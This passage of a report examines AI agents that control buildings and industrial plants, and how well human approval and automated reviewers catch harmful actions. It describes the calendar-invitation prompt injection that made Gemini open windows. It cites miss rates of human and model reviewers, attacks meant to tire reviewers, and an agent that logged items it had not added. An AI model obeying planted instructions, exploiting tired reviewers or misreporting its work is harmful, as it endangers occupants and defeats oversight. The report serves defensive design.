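- Conventional control rules were available as a backup.
- Operators could override the AI at any time.

Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The system acted every five minutes, which is too slow to protect a hall that overheats in five, so the local controls had to provide the fast protection. The system also had a much narrower job than a modern agent. For example, it didn't read email, so it couldn't mistake an email for an instruction. Its success is therefore weak evidence that language-model agents would be safe in the same role, but its safeguards would suit them well.

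Most data center operators today are more cautious than Google was in 2018. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 600 operators which decisions they would let a properly trained AI system make.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as changing setpoints within limits | 35% | 31% |
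| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these or other listed tasks | 6% | 9% |

These figures measure what operators would allow rather than what they currently run. Donnellan and colleagues note that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those that do rarely publish their results. Suppliers are moving faster, with 37% already offering AI features and another 25% developing them, according to Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), which lists cooling and energy management among the most common uses.

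Honeywell launched agents for buildings in October 2026. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the software has an autonomous mode, which the company hasn't switched on. Honeywell's chief technology officer expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three more years, after which customers will decide. Another supplier, Willow, already offers what *Willow live in 47 countries* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes as "supervised, autonomous action". That could mean anything from approving each command to reviewing a weekly summary, so a buyer should ask which commands take effect before a person sees them.

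### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

An agent that controls building systems can also receive instructions from outsiders. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open an apartment's windows, switch on its boiler and turn off its lights. The researchers tested this only on their own accounts.

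The researchers rated possible harm on a five-step scale from negligible to critical. They rated the boiler and the lights moderate, the middle step, but the windows severe, because a burglar could climb in.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google responded by making the assistant ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, handling links more strictly and adding software to detect planted instructions. The researchers had rated most of the risks they studied as high or critical. They estimate that such measures reduce the risks to between very low and medium, based on their own judgement rather than a measured success rate. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent the company videos of the techniques working.

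An office agent that reads contractors' emails would have the same weakness and would control far more equipment. It makes sense for an agent to ask for confirmation before operating a window or a door, but if it asked about every light, people would soon start approving requests without checking them.

### Who watches a building at night?

At night, the only person on duty in an office building may be a security guard who isn't trained on the equipment, and many smaller buildings have nobody. Alarms then go to a remote monitoring centre or an engineer's phone, so the response to a cold store warming at 2 a.m. may depend on whether somebody wakes up.

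Even large building staffs struggle with false alarms. At Nvidia's headquarters, where Honeywell tested its agents, 90% to 95% of the alarms in the security and access system were false, and eight or nine people per shift had to clear them, Lichtenberg reports. Honeywell says a model it trained to sort real alarms from false ones removed up to 90% of unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Staff can open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the model.

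Sorting alarms is a good job for an agent, but the risk is that it dismisses real ones. Suppose a building has 1,000 alarms in a night, of which 50 are real. If the agent removes 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 2% of the real ones, staff see 95 false alarms and 49 real ones. They can give each alarm far more attention, but nobody checks the real alarm that the agent dismissed, which could be from the cold store. The agent should therefore move doubtful alarms down the list instead of deleting them, and alarms for fire or critical rooms should go straight to staff.

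A BMS usually logs alarms, selected readings and the account that sent each command. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the log can't show which of them sent a command, so the agent needs its own account. The log also won't show why the agent acted, so its inputs and reasoning need to be stored separately.

### How harmless actions add up

In buildings, as in plants and on the grid, commands that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent holds a corridor door open to improve airflow, switches off a fan to save electricity, and mutes a smoke detector while contractors are making dust. Anyone could reverse these commands in seconds, but if a fire starts first, smoke may reach the stairs before anyone gets a warning.

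If 10,000 large buildings each cut their demand by 150 kilowatts at the same moment, the grid loses 1,500 megawatts of demand. This could happen if agents from one supplier all responded to the same electricity price or the same faulty update. Limits set for each building wouldn't prevent this, because 150 kilowatts is a normal change for a large building.

Data centres in Virginia caused a drop of this size on 10 July 2024, with no AI agent involved. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a component failed on a high-voltage line at about 19:00. Equipment at both ends of the line then tried repeatedly to reconnect it, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared all of them correctly.

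But many of the data centres counted such disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switched to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency slightly, to 60.047 cycles a second, and it took about four minutes to return to normal. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, so operators disconnected equipment that had been supporting it. The event caused no power outages, but the grid operators had not expected it. Each data centre had followed a sensible rule for protecting its own servers. As Power Magazine points out, a data centre's own event log wouldn't show the resulting strain on the grid as a problem.

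A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a single line failed in northern Virginia, data centres disconnected 2,970 MW of demand, according to the regional grid operator, PJM. The voltage rose, which made other data centres disconnect another 1,099 MW, much as one disconnection led to the next in Spain. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW, and its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

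Six days earlier, US regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such sites. The first are due by the end of 2026, but requirements for the sites to stay connected through minor disturbances are not expected until 2027.

Suppliers of building agents could reduce this risk by adding a random delay to each building's response. If the 10,000 buildings spread their changes over 30 minutes, demand would fall by about 50 MW a minute instead of 1,500 MW at once. The buildings would also need to stagger their return to normal demand, since NERC warns that reconnecting a large amount of demand too quickly can also cause problems.

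### Which functions suit an agent?

An agent can reasonably control the temperature in ordinary rooms, as long as it stays within fixed limits and a conventional controller can take over. It should have much less freedom with equipment that protects people's lives or irreplaceable stock.

| Function | Suitable access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort heating and cooling, ordinary lighting | Changing setpoints within limits | Mistakes are slow or minor, and people notice them |
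| Choosing where idle lifts wait | Changing setpoints within limits | A mistake costs a short wait |
| Sorting alarms | Recommending an order | Staff can still see every alarm |
| Data halls, operating theatres, cold stores | Recommending, unless fast local protection exists | Harm can come within minutes or be permanent |
| Door access | Reading data and recommending | A wrong command can admit an intruder or lock somebody in |
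| Fire alarms, smoke control, emergency exits, lift safety | Reading data only | People may have only minutes to escape |

Fire systems are a poor place to experiment with agents. They are rarely needed, so months of normal operation reveal almost nothing about how an agent would behave in a fire. A burning room can become unsurvivable within about five minutes, and a fan running in the wrong direction can fill the escape route with smoke. Engineers can also work out the correct response in advance and test it, which makes fixed logic a better choice than an agent.

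Doors are harder to separate from the rest of the building because they must keep intruders out but let people escape. An agent told that an intruder is in the building might lock doors that people need in a fire. Exit doors should therefore open from the inside without any software, and the fire alarm should release electronic locks directly, whatever the agent or the BMS has commanded. An agent with a one-way feed of data from these systems can still be useful, for example by reporting a faulty smoke detector or a blocked exit.

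## When does a human in the loop stop a harmful action?

The most common safeguard for AI agents is probably to ask a person to approve their actions. It works only if the person recognises a harmful action and refuses it in time. The nuclear, refining and airline industries have studied for decades how often people manage this, and researchers have recently begun similar experiments with people who supervise agents.

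A person can approve an action before it takes effect (in the loop), watch the agent and step in while it works (on the loop), or review its actions afterwards. Control rooms provide the best evidence on stepping in, because operators there mostly respond to alarms while the plant runs automatically.

### How much time does an operator need?

When safety analysts "credit" an operator's response, they assume it will prevent some accidents, so the plant needs less protection of other kinds. They give this credit only if the operator has enough time to respond.

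The nuclear industry is the most cautious about relying on operators to act quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says a plant should stay safe without operator action for about 30 minutes after the operators learn that something is wrong. International guidance gives possible minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

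ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle; the figure did not come from timing operators. It is based on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after a fault, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. Operators may still act during the half-hour, for example by starting a safety system early, but they must not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. ONR accepts faster responses for simple jobs, such as driving a crane, where the operator is already controlling the load and the right response to an alarm is always to stop.

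Chemical plants allow less time. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say operators should have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, and more than 10 if someone must go into the plant. An alarm that sounds 4 minutes before a tank overflows would therefore not count as a safeguard, even if the average operator closes the valve in 3 minutes.

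Bridges and colleagues, process-safety consultants, also give operators no credit for diagnosing a fault nobody has planned for. This is a problem for anyone who relies on operators to catch an agent's mistakes, because an agent can combine commands in ways nobody expected.

### How often do trained operators fail?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action 1 time in 10, according to its *Control systems*. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to 1 in 100. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE therefore treats an ordinary safety alarm and the operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. A plant that claims a larger reduction has to meet the standards for a safety instrumented system. According to *Benchmarking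 Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a factor of 100.

Time pressure makes errors much more likely. Nuclear estimates from 1983, which Bridges and colleagues still use, put an operator's chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% with 10 minutes and 99% with 40. Their method multiplies the error rate by 10 if the operator has only about two-thirds of the time the task normally needs, and doubles it again under high stress. Under both conditions, an operator who normally fails 1 time in 100 would fail 1 time in 5. These multipliers are rough guides because they come partly from expert judgement.

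Drills give more encouraging results. In 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 kinds of critical alarm, operators always finished responding in time. The average response to each kind of alarm took between 2 and 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30. The true failure rate under those conditions is therefore probably below about 3%. But the operators received a card naming the alarm to imagine, so the drills didn't test whether they would have noticed it among others or stayed calm in real danger.

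### How many alarms can one person handle?

An industry guide quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recommends an average of no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. IChemE calls anything above 10 in 10 minutes an alarm flood. Investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 118 every 10 minutes.

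Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, far too many to read. The regulator advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

An approval request is much like an alarm, since it interrupts someone and requires them to make a judgement. Most software that sends approval requests has no limit on how many it may send comparable to the limits set for alarms.

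### Why do people accept a machine's mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed 3% of those events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were always correct and the aid wasn't.

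Experts are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings presented as an AI system's. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

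The average effect is smaller than these experiments suggest. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But an agent that asks for approval has already chosen an action, so its request always includes a suggestion.

### Does supervising a machine erode skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the tasks they are worst at. Designers automate the routine work and ask the operator to watch for failures. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens, and operators who rarely control a plant are out of practice when a failure forces them to take over, which is also when the plant is hardest to control.

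Later evidence supports much of this argument. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their manual flying skills were mostly intact, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and to recognise failed instruments. They had lost some of the mental skills that supervision requires.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations but wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

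In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents will wear down their supervisors in the same way. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and nobody has yet followed a group of agent supervisors for years. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and giving them regular work without the agent. Drills would help too, and those that Bridges and colleagues describe each took less than 15 minutes.

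### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

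Anthropic also tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while a trained plant operator supposedly fails about 10% of the time. The comparison is rough, but there are good reasons for the difference. An operator has practised a set response to an alarm that rarely sounds, whereas the testers had to spot one bad command among dozens of good ones. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and developers may be more careful with their own. Still, a plant that adds an approval button shouldn't assume its staff will use it as reliably as they respond to a well-designed alarm.

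*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. People interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviewing because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

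Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Does better information help?

Sometimes a request looks harmless because the harm comes from an earlier step. Suppose a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor but forbids it to send the raw invoices. If the agent copies the invoices into a file called "report" and asks to send it, both the recipient and the file name look fine.

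*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind on 80 volunteers, who each used one of four displays and made 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
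| The user's rules and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it took longer to use, and the two fullest displays at least doubled the median time. The last display's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most users do. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display.

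### Can a model do the reviewing?

Anthropic has largely replaced approval requests in Claude Code with an automated reviewer called auto mode, which became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. The agent can usually read files, and edit files within the project, without review. For riskier actions, a separate model compares the proposed command with what the user asked for. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly.

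In the review, a fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and then a slower check reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic published error rates for an early version.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

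In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which people had approved, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic sells this product and designed the comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss. However, the people in the comparison were inattentive. Anthropic accepts that auto mode can't simply replace a careful reviewer when the stakes are high, and it still advises users to check important infrastructure changes themselves.

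Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that reported an 81% miss rate for an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Resilient Cyber, the programmer Simon Willison objects to relying on a model's judgement because it is unpredictable, and prefers fixed restrictions on which files and networks an agent can reach.

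Process safety standards support Willison's point. Even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires a function to fail in no more than 10% of cases. Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in the test where it did better, and nobody has published a comparable test with valves or pumps. A model could usefully screen an agent's commands to a plant, but it would be a poor choice as the final safeguard.

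### Watching an agent and checking its work

People who watch an agent face a different problem, because they get no alert when something needs their attention. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In one food order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people who were checking finished work. With the new display, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

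*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 programmers. An agent wrote code for them that sometimes contained a mistake the automatic tests didn't detect. The programmers fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they failed, they were still highly confident in the result 79% of the time.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

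In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. They finished tasks 13.5% faster with well-timed checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks. But the experiment was designed to save time, and a check that saves rework may not be in the right place to prevent an accident.

Having a person work with an AI doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. An operator who is worse than the agent at running a plant may therefore overrule it at the wrong times.

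### What does each kind of oversight need?

| | Approving before | Watching during | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The action can wait for an answer | The person can notice and stop the harm before it is permanent | The effects can still be undone |
| Independent information | The exact command and its likely effects, from a source other than the agent | Separate sensors and alarms | A log the agent can't change |
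| Competence | Can predict what the action will do | Can take over without the agent | Can recognise a plausible mistake |
| Authority | May refuse without having to justify the delay | May stop the agent at once | May reverse its work and suspend its access |
| Workload | Few enough requests to think about each | Few enough alarms to respond to each | A sample small enough to examine properly |

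Reviewers need the authority to refuse an action, which is easy to overlook. Grid operators need the legal protection that investigators recommended after the 2003 blackout, and a reviewer whose manager complains about every refusal will soon stop refusing.

Reviewing afterwards is the least demanding of the three, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. A review can't undo a fuel spill, though it may reveal a mistake before the agent repeats it.

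A company can also measure whether its reviewers are checking requests carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take to decide and how often they refuse, and planting bad requests that the system will block even if a reviewer approves them. For people who monitor an agent, it recommends timing how long they need to take control competently after a handover. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the agent is effectively working without review.

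### Reviewing 1,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of which can't be undone. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, reviewing all of them takes

**1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes**

This is more than a full working day without a break. At the speeds in Hossain's experiment, the reviewer would need about four and a half hours with the short descriptions and 9 to 11 hours with either of the two fullest displays. Reviewing only the ten irreversible actions would take 5 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 1 hour and 40 minutes at 10 minutes each.

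Now suppose that one of the ten is harmful. A tired reviewer who goes through all 1,000 might catch it 5% of the time, like Anthropic's testers after 50 requests. If software correctly picks out 90% of the irreversible actions, and a reviewer with good information refuses 76% of the harmful ones, as Hossain's volunteers did with the best display, the chance of stopping it is

**0.90 × 0.76 ≈ 68%**

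The two rates come from very different experiments, so the exact difference between them means little. But a reviewer who sees fewer requests is far more likely to catch harmful actions, though they would still miss nearly a third of them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) also found, in a simulation, that more review can be worse. When the software sent every action to a reviewer who began to tire after 25 actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions. No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from Turan's assumptions about how people tire.

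The sorting is the weak point of this approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting routine actions proceed, giving users perhaps 30 seconds to cancel medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for anything irreversible. The 30-second window helps only if the user is watching the screen. A fixed label can also be wrong, because opening a tank's inlet is reversible only while the tank has room. Engineers should therefore write the sorting rules, base them on the state of the equipment as well as the type of command, and not let the agent decide which of its actions need approval.

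### People compared with engineered limits

An engineered limit checks every command the same way, no matter how many came before it. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed the warnings about a mistaken order, but fixed limits still blocked more than half of it. A shutdown function rated at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 fails at most 1 time in 100 when needed, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects even a good operator to fail about that often.

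| Limit | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | A setpoint that is too high or too low | A dangerous combination of permitted values |
| Rate limit | Harm that builds up faster than people can respond | Slow harm, or one very bad action |
| Waiting period | A payment or change that becomes final before anyone can object | Anything nobody looks at during the wait |
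| Independent shutdown | A process that crosses a measured danger point | A hazard with no sensor, or harm from the shutdown itself |
| Automatic return to a safe state | Harm after the agent fails or loses its connection | Harm in systems that are never safe to leave alone |

People still decide where to set these limits and whether to maintain them, so they can still make mistakes, but they do this work under less pressure, when a colleague can check it. The limits at Knight Capital and the switch at the Buncefield fuel depot both failed because of mistakes people made long before the emergencies.

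A person can also consider questions that a limit doesn't cover, such as why a customer wants an unusual material or whether the agent's goal makes sense. People are well suited to these judgements when they are rare and there is plenty of time. A waiting period can provide that time, and a rate limit can keep the damage small if the person makes a mistake.

A person and a limit together are much safer than either alone, as long as they fail independently. If an operator fails 1 time in 10 and a shutdown function fails 1 time in 500, both fail together about 1 time in 5,000. But this calculation is wrong if one broken sensor can make both fail. Bridges and colleagues also don't count an operator as a safeguard against that operator's own mistake. By the same reasoning, the person who gave an agent a bad instruction isn't an independent check on how it carries the instruction out.

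### When waiting for a person makes things worse

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails and the temperature will become dangerous in 4 minutes. An agent notices after 30 seconds and asks for permission to cut off the feed. If the operator takes 5 minutes to understand the problem and answer, the accident happens before the agent gets a reply. An agent with permission to act alone could have prevented it. Similarly, during the Iberian blackout in 2025, operators had to connect voltage-control equipment by hand and ran out of time.

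This is a good reason not to require approval for everything, but a weak reason to give the agent control. Engineers know in advance that the feed should stop if the cooling fails, so they can build that response into a shutdown system and test it. The system will act within seconds, even if the agent misreads the situation or loses its connection. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, ONR expects automatic safety systems to respond without human help.

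Badly designed fixed automation can also kill people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor failed, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct such a fault within about 4 seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than 10 in a simulator. Fast automation therefore needs more than one sensor, and its designers shouldn't rely on a person to correct a fault within a few seconds.

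An agent can still help in an emergency if it is allowed to trigger a shutdown that engineers have already tested. Nobody needs to approve the shutdown, but a person should have to approve the restart. This works for a reactor or a crane that is safe once stopped. Stopping a power grid or the ventilation in an operating theatre is dangerous, so those need conventional controls that can keep them running without the agent.

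## What do laws and official guidance say about human approval?

Governments generally want a person to approve an AI agent's most serious actions, but little of what they have published is binding. Cybersecurity agencies have issued two detailed sets of guidance, both voluntary. The EU's AI Act is law, but its rules for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. None of these documents gives figures for how often human approval stops a harmful action.

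### Guidance for plants and utilities

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are unreliable and tend to hallucinate, or invent plausible but false information. They cite no failure rates or incidents to support the warning, but Joo and Kim have since provided some evidence from a trial in which a model invented setpoint changes.

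The guidance is less clear about what counts as a safety decision. The agencies define safety as physical safety but don't say how to treat a production decision that reduces a safety margin, such as raising a reactor's setpoint to increase output. A plant therefore has to work out in advance which setpoints affect safety.

For other decisions, CISA advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. It cites safety and latency (the delay before a system responds), although adding a person lengthens that delay.

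This advice stops well short of a ban. The agencies even discuss AI that updates control logic, and recommend building in points where a person steps in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also want operators to:

- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI
- set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control
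- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own
- train staff to check its output against other sensors, or their own senses
- ask suppliers for a way to switch AI features off.

### Sending data out instead of letting the agent in

An agent can analyse plant data by logging in to the plant's network or by reading copies that the plant sends to an outside server. CISA prefers the second arrangement, which it calls push-based, because the agent then has no standing access that an attacker could use to get into the network.

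Suppose a water utility wants an agent to look for signs of wear in its pumps. Every minute, a computer inside the plant sends vibration readings through a one-way connection to a server on the office network, where the agent reads them. If someone hides in a maintenance report an instruction to stop the pumps, the agent may treat it as genuine and give the staff bad advice, but it can't send the command to the pumps because the connection only carries data out of the plant.

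A one-way connection only suits agents that read data or make recommendations. An agent that changes setpoints has to be able to send commands to the plant, so its operator loses this protection and must rely on fixed limits and on whoever approves the commands. The agencies' preference for one-way connections therefore also supports keeping most agents in an advisory role.

### Guidance for agents in general

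In May 2026, six agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about AI agents. The agencies' guidance mainly concerns office computing and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology.

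The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out. They give three examples: resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person reviews it.

The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

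The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. They also advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. But they don't define reversibility or set a threshold for it. Companies could therefore disagree about whether a setpoint change is reversible, since restoring the old number is easy but doesn't recover a batch that the change has already ruined.

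The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to leave little need for approving high-impact actions. The two recommendations are consistent if approval is meant for dangerous actions that arise during low-risk tasks. For example, an agent tidying up old files might try to delete the only copy of a safety record.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents are a weak check if they run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake. Using different models would help, but they could still all rely on the same false sensor reading.

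Most of the evidence in the guidance comes from invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool uses the agent to approve payments. Attackers have since exploited an internal AI tool in the Binance theft, although that tool didn't approve the transfers. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked a real incident to the risks it had described and again recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions.

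### What is a safety component under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which need documentation, testing, logs and human oversight. These can include safety components of regulated products that require an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. They can also include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers included infrastructure because failures there could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale, according to *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

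The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, automation or performance, don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

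Under that exception, an agent that adjusts chlorine in drinking water should count as a safety component if a wrong dose could make people ill, even if the supplier sells it as a way to save money.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of how it would classify different systems.

| What the AI system does | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
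| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |
| Forecasts demand for electricity | No |
| Forecasts imbalances on a power grid | No |

The last example is the most doubtful. The European Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but it sees no direct link to harm. By the same reasoning, a system that recommended which power stations to run might not be high-risk either, although a poor choice of stations contributed to the Iberian blackout. Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data counts as a safety component when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it merely enriches an operator's decisions.

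The gas pipeline tool is not covered partly because separate safety systems keep working without it. A supplier could make the same argument for an agent in a plant with an independent shutdown system. Accepting that argument would have the good effect of rewarding plants for having such a system, but the independent switch at the Buncefield fuel depot didn't work.

The infrastructure category also leaves out refineries and chemical plants, although the Act may cover some of their equipment as regulated products. In finance, the high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not payments or trading.

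Some listed systems can avoid high-risk status if they do only a narrow supporting task. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use in infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task.

The European Commission's interpretation could change. It published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

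### What kind of human oversight does the Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

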